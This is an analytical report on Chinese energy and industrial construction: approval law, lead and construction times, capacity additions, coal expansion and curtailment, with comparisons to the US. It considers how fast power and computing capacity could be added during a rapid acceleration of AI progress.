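# How fast China builds power plants, chip factories and data centers, and what that means for an AI takeoff

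## The stages of a large project and who builds in China

China generates more electricity and builds more power plants, long-distance power lines and industrial sites than any other country. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) puts its 2025 output at 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, roughly a third of the world's total and 2.4 times that of the United States. Ministries, state-owned companies, local governments and private firms all take part in construction, under a system of national plans. People who study artificial intelligence are now interested in that system because training and running AI models requires data centers full of specialized chips, which use a great deal of power. Yew and Wen quote OpenAI's warning that an "electron gap" with China threatens the American lead in AI.

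If AI made a country want ten times its current power and computing, who could build it soonest? This matters most in a *takeoff*, a period when AI progress speeds up sharply, partly because AI itself does the research and the building. Demand for chips and electricity could then jump within months, while power plants and chip factories take years to build.

### One power line, from plan to operation

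In December 2025 crews broke ground on an 800-kilovolt direct-current line that will run 700 kilometers from Inner Mongolia to the region around Beijing and Tianjin. It is an ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line, a class that starts at 800 kilovolts for direct current and 1,000 for alternating current. The economist Dana Golden, in *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics*, gives its budget as 17.2 billion yuan, about $2.5 billion, and expects it to operate by 2027.

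Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun describe the steps before groundbreaking in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons* (2026). A line of this size that crosses a provincial border must first be included in the national power development plan. The company then applies to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning body, which has 20 working days to decide, or 40 in complex cases. The environmental authority requires a full impact report and has 60 days to rule on it. The company also needs formal construction plots for the converter stations and, in many provinces, must make a one-time payment to whoever holds the land under the towers.

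The grid company then finances the line and recovers its investment through a transmission charge, which the NDRC sets assuming the line will run for 35 years. Converter stations, which turn alternating current into direct current and back, can make up 60 percent of the fixed cost of a direct-current line, and Chinese manufacturers supply complete systems. After construction, the grid company needs a transmission license and signs connection agreements with the power plants that will feed the line. Those plants have gone through much the same stages. If the grid company is late connecting a wind or solar project, the developer may build the link itself and sell it to the grid company afterwards.

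The official approval deadlines run only from when an authority accepts an application. They look very short, but they exclude the route surveys, feasibility studies and bargaining over a place in the plan that come earlier.

### Lead time and construction time

*Lead time* is the time from when a project is first proposed to when construction starts, including planning, approvals and land acquisition. *Construction time* is the time from then until the project starts operating. Most published comparisons measure only one of these or mix the two, and the choice can change the result by a factor of five or more.

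Golden writes that Chinese UHV lines normally take about two years from approval to energization. The article's evidence is the line from Inner Mongolia, but its two years are the scheduled construction time, counted from groundbreaking rather than approval.

Golden's American example is the Grain Belt Express, an 800-mile line that would carry wind power east from Kansas. Clean Line Energy Partners started the project in 2010. Missouri's utility regulator turned it down around 2015 and rejected a second application on procedural grounds. Landowners in eight Missouri counties fought the line. Clean Line sold the project in 2018 to Invenergy, which won Missouri's approval in 2019 and then faced years of further litigation. Invenergy now aims to start building the first phase in 2026 and operating it in 2029.

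The American line had about 16 years of lead time and three years of construction. The two years given for the Chinese line, which is probably shorter, cover only construction. Comparing those two years with the American total of nearly two decades makes China look almost ten times as fast, but it leaves out the Chinese line's lead time, from the first proposal to December 2025.

Other familiar figures have the same problem and shouldn't be compared with Chinese construction times. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years. Golden cites a median of more than four years for American power projects that came online between 2018 and 2024, but that time starts with the developer's request for a grid connection, so it includes waiting and studies as well as construction.

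During the first two or three years of a takeoff, a country could finish only projects that had already got through their lead time, so how much it added would depend on how many projects were ready and how fast it could build them. After that, the lead time of new projects would also matter. The United States has an enormous queue of proposed power plants, but the size of the queue is a poor guide to how many are ready to build. Only 13 percent of the capacity that requested a grid connection between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

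One American transmission line is also weak evidence about "democracies", which here means the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India. Their records differ widely. Taiwan and South Korea have the leading makers of advanced chips, an industry in which China trails. Building speed varies even within the United States. Texas added nearly 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024, while the Grain Belt Express was in its fourteenth year of lead time.

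### The governments and companies involved

The NDRC drafts national development plans, sets the electricity prices still under state control and approves the largest projects. It also manages the National Energy Administration (NEA), which plans the energy sector, issues licenses and publishes statistics. Provincial governments write their own plans, approve many projects that don't cross provincial borders and decide each year which wind and solar projects can go ahead. City and county governments assemble the land and try to attract investors.

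State Grid, a state-owned company, runs the network across about 80 percent of China's territory. By Golden's figures, it has around 1.1 billion customers and more than 870,000 employees. China Southern Power Grid serves most of the rest, and a smaller state company covers part of Inner Mongolia. Private firms have almost no role in long-distance transmission.

Power plants have a much wider set of owners. The central government owns several giant generating companies, including China Energy Investment, Huaneng and Three Gorges. Provinces and cities own others, such as Zhejiang Energy. Private companies such as Jinko Power, which grew out of a solar-panel manufacturer, and Tongwei, which makes solar cells and runs solar farms, compete with both. State banks such as the China Development Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China lend to public and private builders. The private companies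 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance order and run data centers, as do the state-owned telephone carriers.

### How a Five-Year Plan becomes a list of projects

Every five years the Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council (China's cabinet) drafts a plan from them, and the national legislature approves it. *Two Sessions*, China Policy's analysis of the legislature's 2026 meeting, reports that a new planning law makes this sequence mandatory. The draft of the fifteenth plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, contained 109 major projects in six areas, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

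EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, uses "project" loosely. Some entries are single works, such as the hydropower scheme on the lower Yarlung Tsangpo River in Tibet. Others are targets, such as about 110 GW of nuclear power in operation or at least 420 GW of capacity to send electricity from west to east. The entry for a national computing network commits the government to build computing infrastructure and a platform to monitor and schedule its use, but gives no site or number.

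More detailed plans fill in the outline. The NEA published its energy plan on 25 June 2026. China Policy's *blueprint for new energy system with over C¥20 tn in investment* reports that officials expect 5,400 GW of generating capacity by 2030 and more than 20 trillion yuan of investment in energy projects. State Grid alone plans to spend up to 4 trillion yuan over the five years, 40 percent more than in the previous five, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). All 31 provincial-level governments also publish plans. Zhejiang's includes a goal of 90 GW of additional solar, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the provincial documents.

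Each year the NDRC turns part of this into funded projects. On 31 December 2025 it released an early batch of projects for 2026 and central budget investment, together worth about 295 billion yuan, as Xinhua reported in *China rolls out early-batch major projects to accelerate investment* (2025). The NDRC also announced that it had recently approved several large projects, including a new airport for Guangzhou and a ferry crossing between Zhanjiang and Haikou. Both also appear in the Five-Year Plan, whose draft reached the legislature more than two months later. For projects like these, the plan confirmed choices officials had already made, and much of the lead time fell in the previous plan's years.

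Under the plan's final chapter, officials are to approve the listed major projects faster and give them priority for sites, land and money, and the central government guarantees the land for individual major projects. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the plan's climate questions adds that the designation steers bank lending and gives the developer an implicit government guarantee. Targets also count in the performance reviews of governors, party secretaries and the heads of state-owned companies.

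Only some of the plan's targets are binding. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the finished plan lists a 25 percent share for non-fossil energy in 2030 as binding and economic growth as "anticipatory", or indicative. Governments divide up binding targets and assign responsibility for them, but for indicative targets in industry they commit only to creating favorable conditions.

Provinces and state-owned companies also act on their own initiative. Carbon Brief found that in the previous five years they planned very large wind and solar projects, far in excess of the central government's targets. The planning law of March 2026 may narrow that freedom. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* explains that provincial and lower governments must now align their plans with higher ones. China Policy sees the law as a curb on unplanned local projects and the hidden debts behind them. If the curb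 works, it could prevent a lot of wasteful spending, but it could also reduce the local enthusiasm that produced the overshoot in wind and solar. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

### What "state-directed" means in each industry

Writers often call all of this state-directed, which is true but covers arrangements that have little in common.

UHV lines are the closest to being centrally controlled. The NDRC approves a line that crosses provinces, and a state grid company builds it. Provinces can negotiate over compensation and jobs, but Golden writes that they cannot veto the route. Reactors are similar. The central government approves them, and a handful of state-owned companies build them. It approved ten in 2025, according to Sxcoal's *China's 2025 energy supply reaps best results of the 14th FYP, NEA*. Foreign investors may not control a nuclear plant.

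The central government has less control over most solar farms. Since 2014 developers have only had to file a solar project with the authorities, not get the investment approved, although the project still needs a place in the province's annual plan. State-owned and private developers compete to build solar farms, and provinces compete to attract them. Beijing is more involved in the giant desert bases, which it lists by region and plans together with the transmission lines that carry their power to other provinces.

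A national investment fund puts capital into chipmakers such as SMIC, and cities compete for chip factories, or *fabs*, by offering land and their own investment. In its Five-Year Plan, China pledges "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. Such measures can direct money and engineers to the problem, but a working fab depends on equipment and know-how that an approval cannot supply.

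The government mostly influences where data centers are built. A national policy called Eastern Data, Western Compute favors inland regions with cheap power and land. Cloud companies and telephone carriers decide how much to order, and they carry much of the risk if customers don't come. Golden writes that when the central government designates a data center cluster, planners prepare the grid connection in parallel, though provincial grid companies still run into construction bottlenecks and trouble over land.

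In a takeoff, China would therefore have to rely on several systems at once. Beijing could order more power lines immediately, but adding useful computing capacity would require private companies to obtain chips and want more data centers.

### Nameplate capacity and energy

Reports on China's power plant construction usually measure it in gigawatts of *nameplate capacity*, the most power a plant can produce. But a data center needs energy around the clock, and a gigawatt of one kind of plant can deliver several times as much energy as a gigawatt of another.

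Chinese statisticians express the difference as hours of use, meaning a year's output divided by capacity. A year has 8,760 hours. For 2025, 联合资信's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), a power-industry review by a Chinese credit-rating firm, gives 7,809 hours for nuclear plants and 1,088 for solar. So:

- 1 GW of nuclear × 7,809 hours = about 7.8 terawatt-hours (TWh)
- 1 GW of solar × 1,088 hours = about 1.1 TWh

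Roughly 7 GW of solar produces as much electricity in a year as 1 GW of nuclear. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, which would take about 8 GW of solar, plus batteries or other plants for the night.

A low number of hours does not always reflect a physical limit. China's thermal plants, most of which burn coal, ran for 4,147 hours in 2025, 232 fewer than the year before. Many could run longer if grid operators called on them, so part of the fleet is a reserve of energy for a sudden rise in demand, though a smaller one at peak hours, when the plants are already busy. Solar panels provide no such reserve after dark. Wind and solar together made up 47.3 percent of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 and supplied 22 percent of the year's electricity, according to NEA figures in Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025*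 (2026).

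## What national statistics show about power capacity

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about twice Germany's total, according to AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Solar made up 315 GW of that, wind 119 GW, and coal and gas about 93 GW. Some reports, such as Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* (2026), give 311 GW for solar, but the National Energy Administration's own figure is 315.07 GW, according to PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026).

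The United States installed 43 GW of solar in the same year, according to SEIA's *U.S. Adds 43 GW of New Solar Capacity in 2025*. China installed about seven times as much, or three times as much after adjusting for the larger size of its power system. REN21's *Case Study* (2026) reports that China added more than half of the world's new solar capacity and 68 percent of its new wind capacity. The rest of the world therefore added less than 315 GW of solar and about 56 GW of wind.

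China's lead is even wider in coal. The world added nearly 100 GW of coal power in 2025, and China built 78 GW of it, according to *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026). India, which has the second-largest coal fleet, took the ten years from 2015 to 2024 to add about as much as China did in 2025.

Building slowed sharply in 2026. China added 158.7 GW in the first half, and solar additions fell 66 percent from a year earlier, according to Mercom India's *China's Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%* (2026). Total capacity was 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is about 270 GW more than at the end of 2025. China had added 398 GW in the same ten months of 2025, according to National Energy Administration figures republished by CEEP, a Chinese energy research center.

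In July, the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, still expected about 400 GW of new capacity for the whole of 2026, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Reaching that total would require about 130 GW in November and December. China added 145 GW in the last two months of 2025, so the forecast is within reach.

### The solar rush and the drop after it

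Solar accounts for practically all of the slowdown. Wind grew by about 70 GW in the first ten months of both years.

The cause was a change in how wind and solar plants earn money. China had long relied on feed-in tariffs, under which the grid company buys a plant's output at a price the government sets. The government ended that system for new projects connected from 1 June 2025 and made them sell at market prices, while plants connected earlier kept better terms. Market prices particularly worry solar developers because all the panels in a region produce at the same midday hours, when power is cheapest. Developers with half-finished solar farms in early 2025 therefore had a strong reason to finish them by May.

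The NEA's figures, reported piecemeal over two years, show what happened:

| Solar capacity added (GW) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 212 | about 72 |
| July to September | 28 | about 39 |
| October | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| November and December | 62 | not yet published |

*China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026) gives the nine-month totals used for the table, and Mercom India's *China's Solar Growth Rebounds in October with 12.6 GW New Capacity* (2025) gives the figure for the third quarter of 2025. *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) gives the October 2026 figure. The two entries marked "about" are calculated from the reported 66 percent fall.

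The 66 percent drop is from the most exceptional half-year on record to an ordinary one. From July 2026 onwards, China installed more solar than in the same months of 2025. But installations have not returned to their earlier trend. China installed 277 GW of solar in 2024 and only about 124 GW in the first ten months of 2026.

Some of the weakness may last. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) notes that provinces have wide leeway in running the new pricing system, so developers are unsure what they will earn. Rooftop and other small-scale solar also faces worsening returns and new limits on selling power to the grid.

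The rush is the most informative episode in these statistics for thinking about a takeoff. It shows that Chinese industry could supply and connect more than 8 GW of solar a week for six months once developers had a strong enough reason to hurry. But many of those developers must already have had sites and permission, so the rush mainly measures how fast China can finish projects that are ready. The drop afterwards shows that expected income, rather than factories or construction crews, limited how fast China added solar in 2026.

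### The target for 2030

Under the NEA's energy plan, officials expect China to have 5,400 GW of power capacity by 2030, 1,510 GW more than the 3,890 GW it had at the end of 2025.

A separate plan for renewables, which the NDRC and NEA published in July 2026, accounts for most of the increase. Patel and Liu (2026) report in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* that it sets a goal of 3,500 GW of renewable capacity, up from 2,340 GW in 2025, including more than 2,800 GW of wind and solar. If the two plans count capacity the same way, coal, gas and nuclear would make up the remaining 350 GW or so of the total increase.

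China's new targets imply slower growth than it has already achieved. Total capacity would need to grow by roughly 300 GW a year, compared with 543 GW in 2025. Wind and solar would need to grow by only about 160 GW a year from mid-2026, compared with 434 GW in 2025. China reached its previous 2030 wind and solar target of 1,200 GW six years early. The new targets are better read as levels officials are confident of reaching than as estimates of what the country could build.

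### Coal since the shortages of 2021

Officials justify new coal plants as security against blackouts. In 2021 coal became so expensive that power plants, which had to sell electricity at government-set prices, cut their output. Extreme weather and weak hydropower caused more shortages in 2022. Some factories stopped work and one city imposed rolling blackouts, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. The central government signaled that it wanted more coal plants, and provincial governments, which have the authority to approve them, did so.

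China permitted more than 100 GW of new coal power a year in 2022 and 2023, according to S&P Global's *China approves 25 GW of new coal power projects in H1 2025* (2025). Construction starts reached 95 GW in 2024, and completions followed in 2025, when 78 GW entered operation, the most in a decade. Qin, Shearer and Schaepe (2026) found in *Built to peak* that permits had fallen to 45 GW by then, a four-year low, while another 83 GW started construction.

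The gap between permits and completions widened in 2026. In *Built for backup, contracted to run*, Qin and Shearer (2026) count 30 GW of coal capacity completed in the first half of the year, 25.4 GW started and only 8.6 GW permitted. An April policy document had called for "reasonable" control of coal capacity and generation. Developers still proposed or revived about 90 GW of projects in the same six months. Most of the plants opening now result from decisions made in 2022 and 2023. Qin told the Associated Press, "Once permits are issued, projects are difficult to reverse" (*Why China is building so many coal plants*, Manila Bulletin, 2026).

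These counts come from Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks every known coal unit of 30 megawatts or more. Its researchers and their partners at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air want China to stop expanding coal, and they reject the official reason for the expansion. They mainly argue that a rigid grid caused the shortages, not a lack of plants. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* (2025) gives the best evidence for this, reporting that the northeast in 2020 and Sichuan in 2022 kept exporting electricity to other provinces while their own customers went short.

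That point is strong for those two episodes but weaker as a guide to the future, because peak demand keeps rising and most new capacity can't be relied on to meet it. Under the renewables plan's targets for 2030, grid operators should be able to count on 11 percent of wind capacity and 6 percent of solar capacity at critical times, with help from on-site batteries. At those rates, the 434 GW of wind and solar built in 2025 would provide about 32 GW on a difficult winter evening. In its February forecast, the China Electricity Council expected more than 400 GW to be added in 2026 but counted only about 100 GW of it as effective capacity, roughly the expected rise in peak demand.

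China has to fill that gap, but not necessarily with coal. It also added about 74 GW of storage in 2025, nearly as much as its new coal capacity. Storage can cover an evening peak but not a windless week. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is about how many such weeks the system must be ready for.

### How much energy the new plants can deliver

Multiplying each type of capacity by its typical hours of use gives the energy that the 2025 additions should produce in a full year:

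| | Added in 2025 | Hours a year (capacity factor) | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 1,088 (12%) | 343 TWh |
| Wind | 119 GW | 2,000 (23%) | 239 TWh |
| Coal and gas | 93 GW | 4,147 (47%) | 386 TWh |

The hours for solar and for coal and gas are the national averages for 2025. The figure for wind is an assumption, chosen to roughly match the 2,300 TWh that wind and solar together generated that year. The table leaves out about 16 GW of other plants, mostly hydropower.

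On these assumptions, 527 GW of nameplate capacity would generate 968 TWh a year, the same as 110 GW running continuously. That estimate is too high, because electricity from coal fell in 2025 even though the coal fleet grew. Qin and colleagues put the fall at 1 percent, and *China coal-fired power generation falls in 2025 as renewables outpace demand growth* (Gurky, 2026) reports a Wood Mackenzie estimate of 1.9 percent. The new coal plants reduced the running time of older ones and added no energy overall.

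New wind and solar plants are therefore the fairer test, and they would generate 582 TWh in a full year. That would cover the 494 TWh growth in Chinese demand in 2025, with 88 TWh to spare. The measured increase in output was a little lower. *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026) reports that growth in wind, solar and biomass generation equaled 97.1 percent of the growth in demand. The two results match only approximately because plants finished during 2025 ran for just part of the year.

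A surplus of 88 TWh would run data centers drawing a steady 10 GW. This is useful, but far less than one might expect from the headline figure of 543 GW. Even in its record year, China needed most of its new clean energy to meet growing demand from factories, air conditioners and electric cars.

### Idle plants and wasted power

China's larger reserve is in plants it has already built. In the first ten months of 2026, the country's power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours, 214 fewer than a year earlier, after a fall of 260 hours in the same months of 2025. Part of the decline comes from new solar farms, which run for few hours and so lower the average even if every other plant runs as much as before.

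The figures for coal alone don't have that problem, and they also fell. Coal plants averaged 1,998 hours in the first half of 2026, the lowest for a first half since 2021, although electricity demand rose 5.3 percent. Another 274 GW of coal capacity has permits or is under construction. Qin and Shearer calculate that the average plant will run at about 42 percent of capacity in 2030 if all of this capacity opens, few old plants close, and coal generation stays at its 2025 level.

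Recently approved coal plants were expected to run for more than 4,800 hours a year. If China's whole 1,263 GW coal fleet ran that long instead of its 2025 average, it would generate over 800 TWh more a year, enough to supply a steady load of about 94 GW. China could use this extra output within months, outside peak hours, if it had enough fuel and transmission capacity.

China also wastes a great deal of wind and solar power through *curtailment*, which is when grid operators tell plants to produce less than they could because local demand or power lines can't absorb the output. Qin and Shearer estimate that curtailment reached 360 TWh in the first half of 2026, or 26.1 percent of potential output. Their figure is up 49 percent from a year earlier and exceeds the 258 TWh increase in demand.

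That estimate includes curtailment that official reports omit, so it is less certain than the capacity figures. With the NEA's figures for wind and solar output, the same 360 TWh gives a share closer to 22 percent. Either way, the loss is very large, equal to about 82 GW of continuous power over the six months.

A data center could use only some of this wasted power. The waste is concentrated in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, where estimated rates are about 15 to 30 percent, compared with under 3 percent in coastal provinces such as Guangdong and Zhejiang. It also comes in bursts, when the sun is high or the wind is strong, so data centers in those inland provinces would still need batteries or coal power for the rest of the day.

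Contracts make the problem worse because in 2026 coal generators must sign annual contracts for 60 to 70 percent of the electricity they delivered the year before, which reserves part of the market before any wind or solar plant can compete for it. A government that urgently needed power could change that rule much faster than it could build new power lines.

### Why the totals don't measure building time

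Annual additions are good evidence of industrial capacity. To connect 543 GW in a year, China needed enormous supplies of equipment and labor, and it makes most of the equipment itself. REN21 puts China's share of world manufacturing at 80 percent for both solar equipment and batteries, and 60 percent for transformers, which every power plant and data center needs.

The totals don't show how long any one project took. A country that finishes 100 GW every year could be taking two years to build each plant, with 200 GW under construction at any time, or ten years, with 1,000 GW under construction.

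Dividing the capacity under construction by the capacity completed each year gives a rough average building time if starts and completions are about equal, which is nearly true of Chinese coal. About 204 GW of coal capacity was under construction in mid-2026 and 78 GW was completed in 2025, which gives 2.6 years, excluding lead time before construction. Stalled projects would inflate this figure, but it fits the wave of permits in 2022 and 2023 that became a wave of completions in 2025.

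## How Chinese law says projects are approved

The estimate of 2.6 years to build a Chinese coal plant is measured from groundbreaking. Before then, the developer has to get a series of official approvals. The approvals it needs depend mainly on who is paying for the project and what they want to build.

### Review, approval and filing

China has three procedures for deciding whether an investment may go ahead. Government review (*shenpi*) is for projects the state pays for, such as a public hospital. Project approval (*hezhun*) is for company investments of types the State Council has listed. Filing (*bei'an*) is for all other company investments.

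Government review is the most demanding. Officials examine a proposal, then a feasibility study, then a preliminary design with its budget. Wen (2026) explains in *从“13号文”看城投转型及未来投资方向* that government review applies when a government invests directly, puts capital into the project or will in effect have to repay the debt. Under April 2026 guidelines from the State Council's office, officials are responsible for these decisions for life. They may not present a state-funded project as a company project to get an easier review.

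When a state-owned company spends its own money, the project counts as a company investment, so State Grid's lines go through project approval. Subsidies don't change the procedure. Under the NDRC's *企业投资项目核准和备案管理办法*, a company applies for a grant or subsidized loan after its project has cleared approval or filing, so a chip factory with a large city subsidy can still be a filing project. Which procedure applies is less clear when the city also puts in capital, because officials then have to judge whose investment it is.

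The rules for approval and filing are in the State Council's *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例* (2016), a regulation in force since February 2017. The criteria for approval, which do not include profitability, are whether the project threatens national security, fits official plans and industrial policy, uses resources sensibly and avoids harm to major public interests.

The approving authority normally has 20 working days to decide. If a project is complex or other bodies need to comment, the regulation allows up to 40 more, for a maximum of 60, not the 40 days that Gao, Wang and Li (2026) give for complex power lines in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. The time outside consultants spend evaluating the project, normally up to 30 working days, doesn't count toward these limits. A company could therefore wait 90 working days, more than four months, without any official missing a deadline.

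Filing requires almost no decision from officials. The company enters the project's location, size, contents and cost on a national online platform and declares that the project complies with industrial policy. The filing is complete once the authority has received all the information. Officials can still object later if they find that the project is of a banned type or needs approval.

The penalties also differ. A company that builds without a required approval faces an order to stop and a fine of 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the total investment. For the 17.2-billion-yuan line from Inner Mongolia, the fine would be 17 to 86 million yuan. A company that fails to file and then ignores an order to do so pays a fine of 20,000 to 50,000 yuan.

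### Who decides on which projects

The types of investment that need approval are in a catalogue attached to the State Council's *国务院关于发布政府核准的投资项目目录（2016年本）的通知* (2016). It was still the reference in 2025, as the Xuchang Development and Reform Commission's *发展改革领域市场准入负面清单（2025年版）* (2025) shows. For the projects that matter most here, it gives these results:

| Project | Procedure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
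| Nuclear plant | Approval | State Council |
| Coal plant | Approval | Province, within a national construction plan |
| Hydropower of 500 MW or more on a river that crosses provinces | Approval | NDRC, or the State Council if the plant reaches 3,000 MW or displaces 10,000 people |
| Other hydropower, except pumped storage | Approval | Local government |
| Wind farm | Approval | Local government, within a national plan and yearly volume |
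| Power line of 500 kilovolts or more between provinces | Approval | NDRC |
| Power line of 500 kilovolts or more within a province | Approval | Province |
| Solar farm | Filing | Local office receives the filing |
| Chip factory, data center or ordinary factory | Filing | Local office receives the filing |

Under the catalogue, a company needs the State Council's approval for a very large theme park, but can file a chip factory costing billions of dollars with a local office. Some factories do need approval, including those that make cars, aircraft and certain petrochemicals.

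The central government used to decide much more. The State Council's *Catalogue of Investment Projects Approved by the Government (2004)* required central approval for coal plants and pumped-storage stations, both of which provinces now approve. For coal plants, the central government instead limits the quantity that provinces may approve.

Wen writes that provinces often passed part of their approval authority to development areas and free trade zones. The April 2026 guidelines forbid this where national rules assign the decision to the province. They also call for updating the catalogue, so the table may soon change.

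### The other consents

A developer with an approval or a completed filing still can't start building. The other main consents, with their official time limits, are:

| Consent | Time limit | When the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and land pre-review | 20 working days, plus 10 | Before project approval |
| Environmental impact assessment | 60 days for a full report, 30 for a short form | Before construction |
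| Energy-conservation review | 20 working days, plus 10 | Before construction |
| Soil and water conservation plan | 20 working days, plus 10 | Before construction |
| Grid connection | A date in the contract | Before operation |

The limit of 20 working days, with a possible extension of 10, comes from the Administrative Licensing Law, which sets a general maximum for permits. Ministries can promise faster decisions, and time spent on hearings and expert reviews doesn't count toward the limit.

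Site pre-review comes early because the approving authority wants to see the result. The Hunan Development and Reform Commission's *湖南省发展和改革委员会行政许可裁量权基准* lists the documents needed to approve a large reservoir. They include the site pre-review, a plan for resettling residents and, where unrest is a danger, an assessment of "social stability risk", which is an official estimate of how likely people are to protest.

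The environmental review a project needs depends on its expected impact. The State Council's *建设项目环境保护管理条例* (1998) requires a full report for projects that could do major harm, a short form for those with light effects, and only a registration for those with very little impact. A large solar farm on open ground normally needs the short form, while a long power line generally needs the full report.

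The energy-conservation review examines how efficiently a project will use energy. The NDRC exempts industries where it sees little energy to save, and its 2017 list includes wind, solar, hydropower, nuclear and grid projects. The review therefore matters mostly for coal plants, factories and data centers. The soil and water plan sets out how the builder will prevent erosion, which is important for power bases in the desert.

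Companies can pursue the environmental, energy and soil consents in parallel with project approval. Until the law changed in 2016, the environmental assessment had to come before project approval. Since then, developers have needed it only before construction, and the State Council's *国务院关于修改《建设项目环境保护管理条例》的决定* (2017) added this rule to the regulations. Xinhua (2026) reports that the April guidelines also merge parallel consents that the same department handles.

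On paper, a simple project with all its documents ready could get every approval in about three months. The site review would take four weeks, and the longest of the parallel consents would take another 60 days.

Gao and colleagues explain that the grid company must put a construction timetable in its connection agreement with the power plant. If the two sides can't agree on terms, the regulator mediates and can then impose a decision. A plant that loses money because the grid company fails to connect it can claim compensation, and the NEA can fine the grid company up to the same amount.

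### What the 2026 environmental code changed

China's legislature passed an Ecological and Environmental Code on 12 March 2026, and it took effect on 15 August, according to CMS's *China introduces landmark ecological and environmental code* (2026). The code absorbed ten pollution-control laws. One was the Environmental Impact Assessment Law, which lapsed when the code took effect, according to Climate Cooperation China.

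The basic requirement for builders looks much the same under the National People's Congress's *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which, like the old law, provides for assessments of both government plans and individual construction projects. The assessment is now called an "ecological and environmental impact assessment", and its definition explicitly covers ecological effects, which could mean more fieldwork for a solar base in fragile desert. The code has been in force for less than four months, which is too short to tell whether approvals have become slower or faster.

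The code's rules on lawsuits may matter more. AQLI's *With new environmental law, China expands its 'war on pollution'* (2026) reports that some observers expect the code to make it harder for the public to challenge government actions that could harm the environment.

### Plans and courts

Chinese projects can move quickly partly because of the legal deadlines, but more because the national plan largely settles whether a project is needed. Officials judge an application by whether it fits the plan, so a power line already in the plan has passed the most important test before the company applies. In the United States, the developer has to prove need separately in each state. Missouri's regulators rejected the Grain Belt Express power line in 2015 partly because they doubted that the state needed it.

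Plans also connect projects that different authorities approve. Under the catalogue, the NDRC approves a desert power base's transmission line, the province approves its coal plants, local governments approve its wind farms, and developers file its solar farms. Nobody has to coordinate these decisions from scratch, because the NDRC and NEA have already put the base and the line in the same plan.

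This coordination has often been poor. *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?* (Ren, Branstetter and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research finding that agencies often approved power plants and lines without clear criteria for how much to build or where. The heavy curtailment of 2026 suggests that the problem persists.

Opponents also have few ways to stop a project in court. Under China's Administrative Litigation Law, officials' decisions normally stay in force while a court considers a challenge. Registered environmental groups can sue a company over damage to the environment, but only prosecutors can sue a government agency on the public's behalf.

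These suits occasionally succeed. Friends of Nature, a Chinese environmental group, sued over a dam on the Jiasa River in Yunnan that would have flooded habitat of the endangered green peafowl. In 2020 a court in Kunming ordered the developer to stop building. The case became famous in China because such orders are rare. Even then, the group had to sue the developer and its consultant, not the officials who had approved the dam.

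### Refusals and pauses

The same system can also stop construction on a scale that would be difficult in a democracy. When the State Council issued the 2016 catalogue, it barred local authorities from filing any project that would add capacity in steel, aluminum, cement, flat glass or shipbuilding. It told other agencies to refuse such projects land, environmental approval and new credit. In principle, approvals of new coal mines stopped for three years.

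Approval doesn't guarantee that a project will be built. Local governments approved nearly 200 GW of coal plants in 2015 alone, and Ren and colleagues report that the central government then cancelled or suspended up to 90 GW of projects in 2016 and 2017. An approval also lapses if the company hasn't started building within two years, with one possible extension of up to a year.

The April 2026 guidelines add a more general restriction. Wen writes that, with the State Council's consent, authorities can temporarily halt both approvals and filings in industries with serious "disorderly competition". In a takeoff, even the filing procedure, normally almost automatic, would therefore be available only as long as Beijing allowed it. Chip factories and data centers would probably be among the last projects the government would block during an AI boom. Solar-panel factories are a more likely target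 after years of price wars.

Local debt is another obstacle. Since early 2024 the central government has tightly restricted new state-funded projects in 12 heavily indebted provinces, apart from those for basic public needs and major national projects. Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Qinghai and Ningxia are on the list, and all have cheap wind and solar power that data centers could use. The restriction doesn't cover private data centers, but it could delay the roads or water supply that local governments would otherwise build for them.

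### American and German practice

An American developer needs approval from several levels of government that don't answer to each other. A solar farm on private land may need only a county land-use permit, some state permits and a grid connection. If the project uses federal land, money or permits, a federal agency must also review its environmental effects. For the largest projects, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average.

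Congress set a two-year limit for these statements in 2023. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to the agencies that write them. Both changes should reduce delay, though opponents can still sue under other environmental laws and in state courts.

Long power lines are the hardest to get approved. Golden explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity trade between states, generally cannot choose a route or overrule a state that refuses a permit. A 2021 law made an exception for corridors that the Department of Energy designates. Golden says a new line between regions usually takes 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for a power plant.

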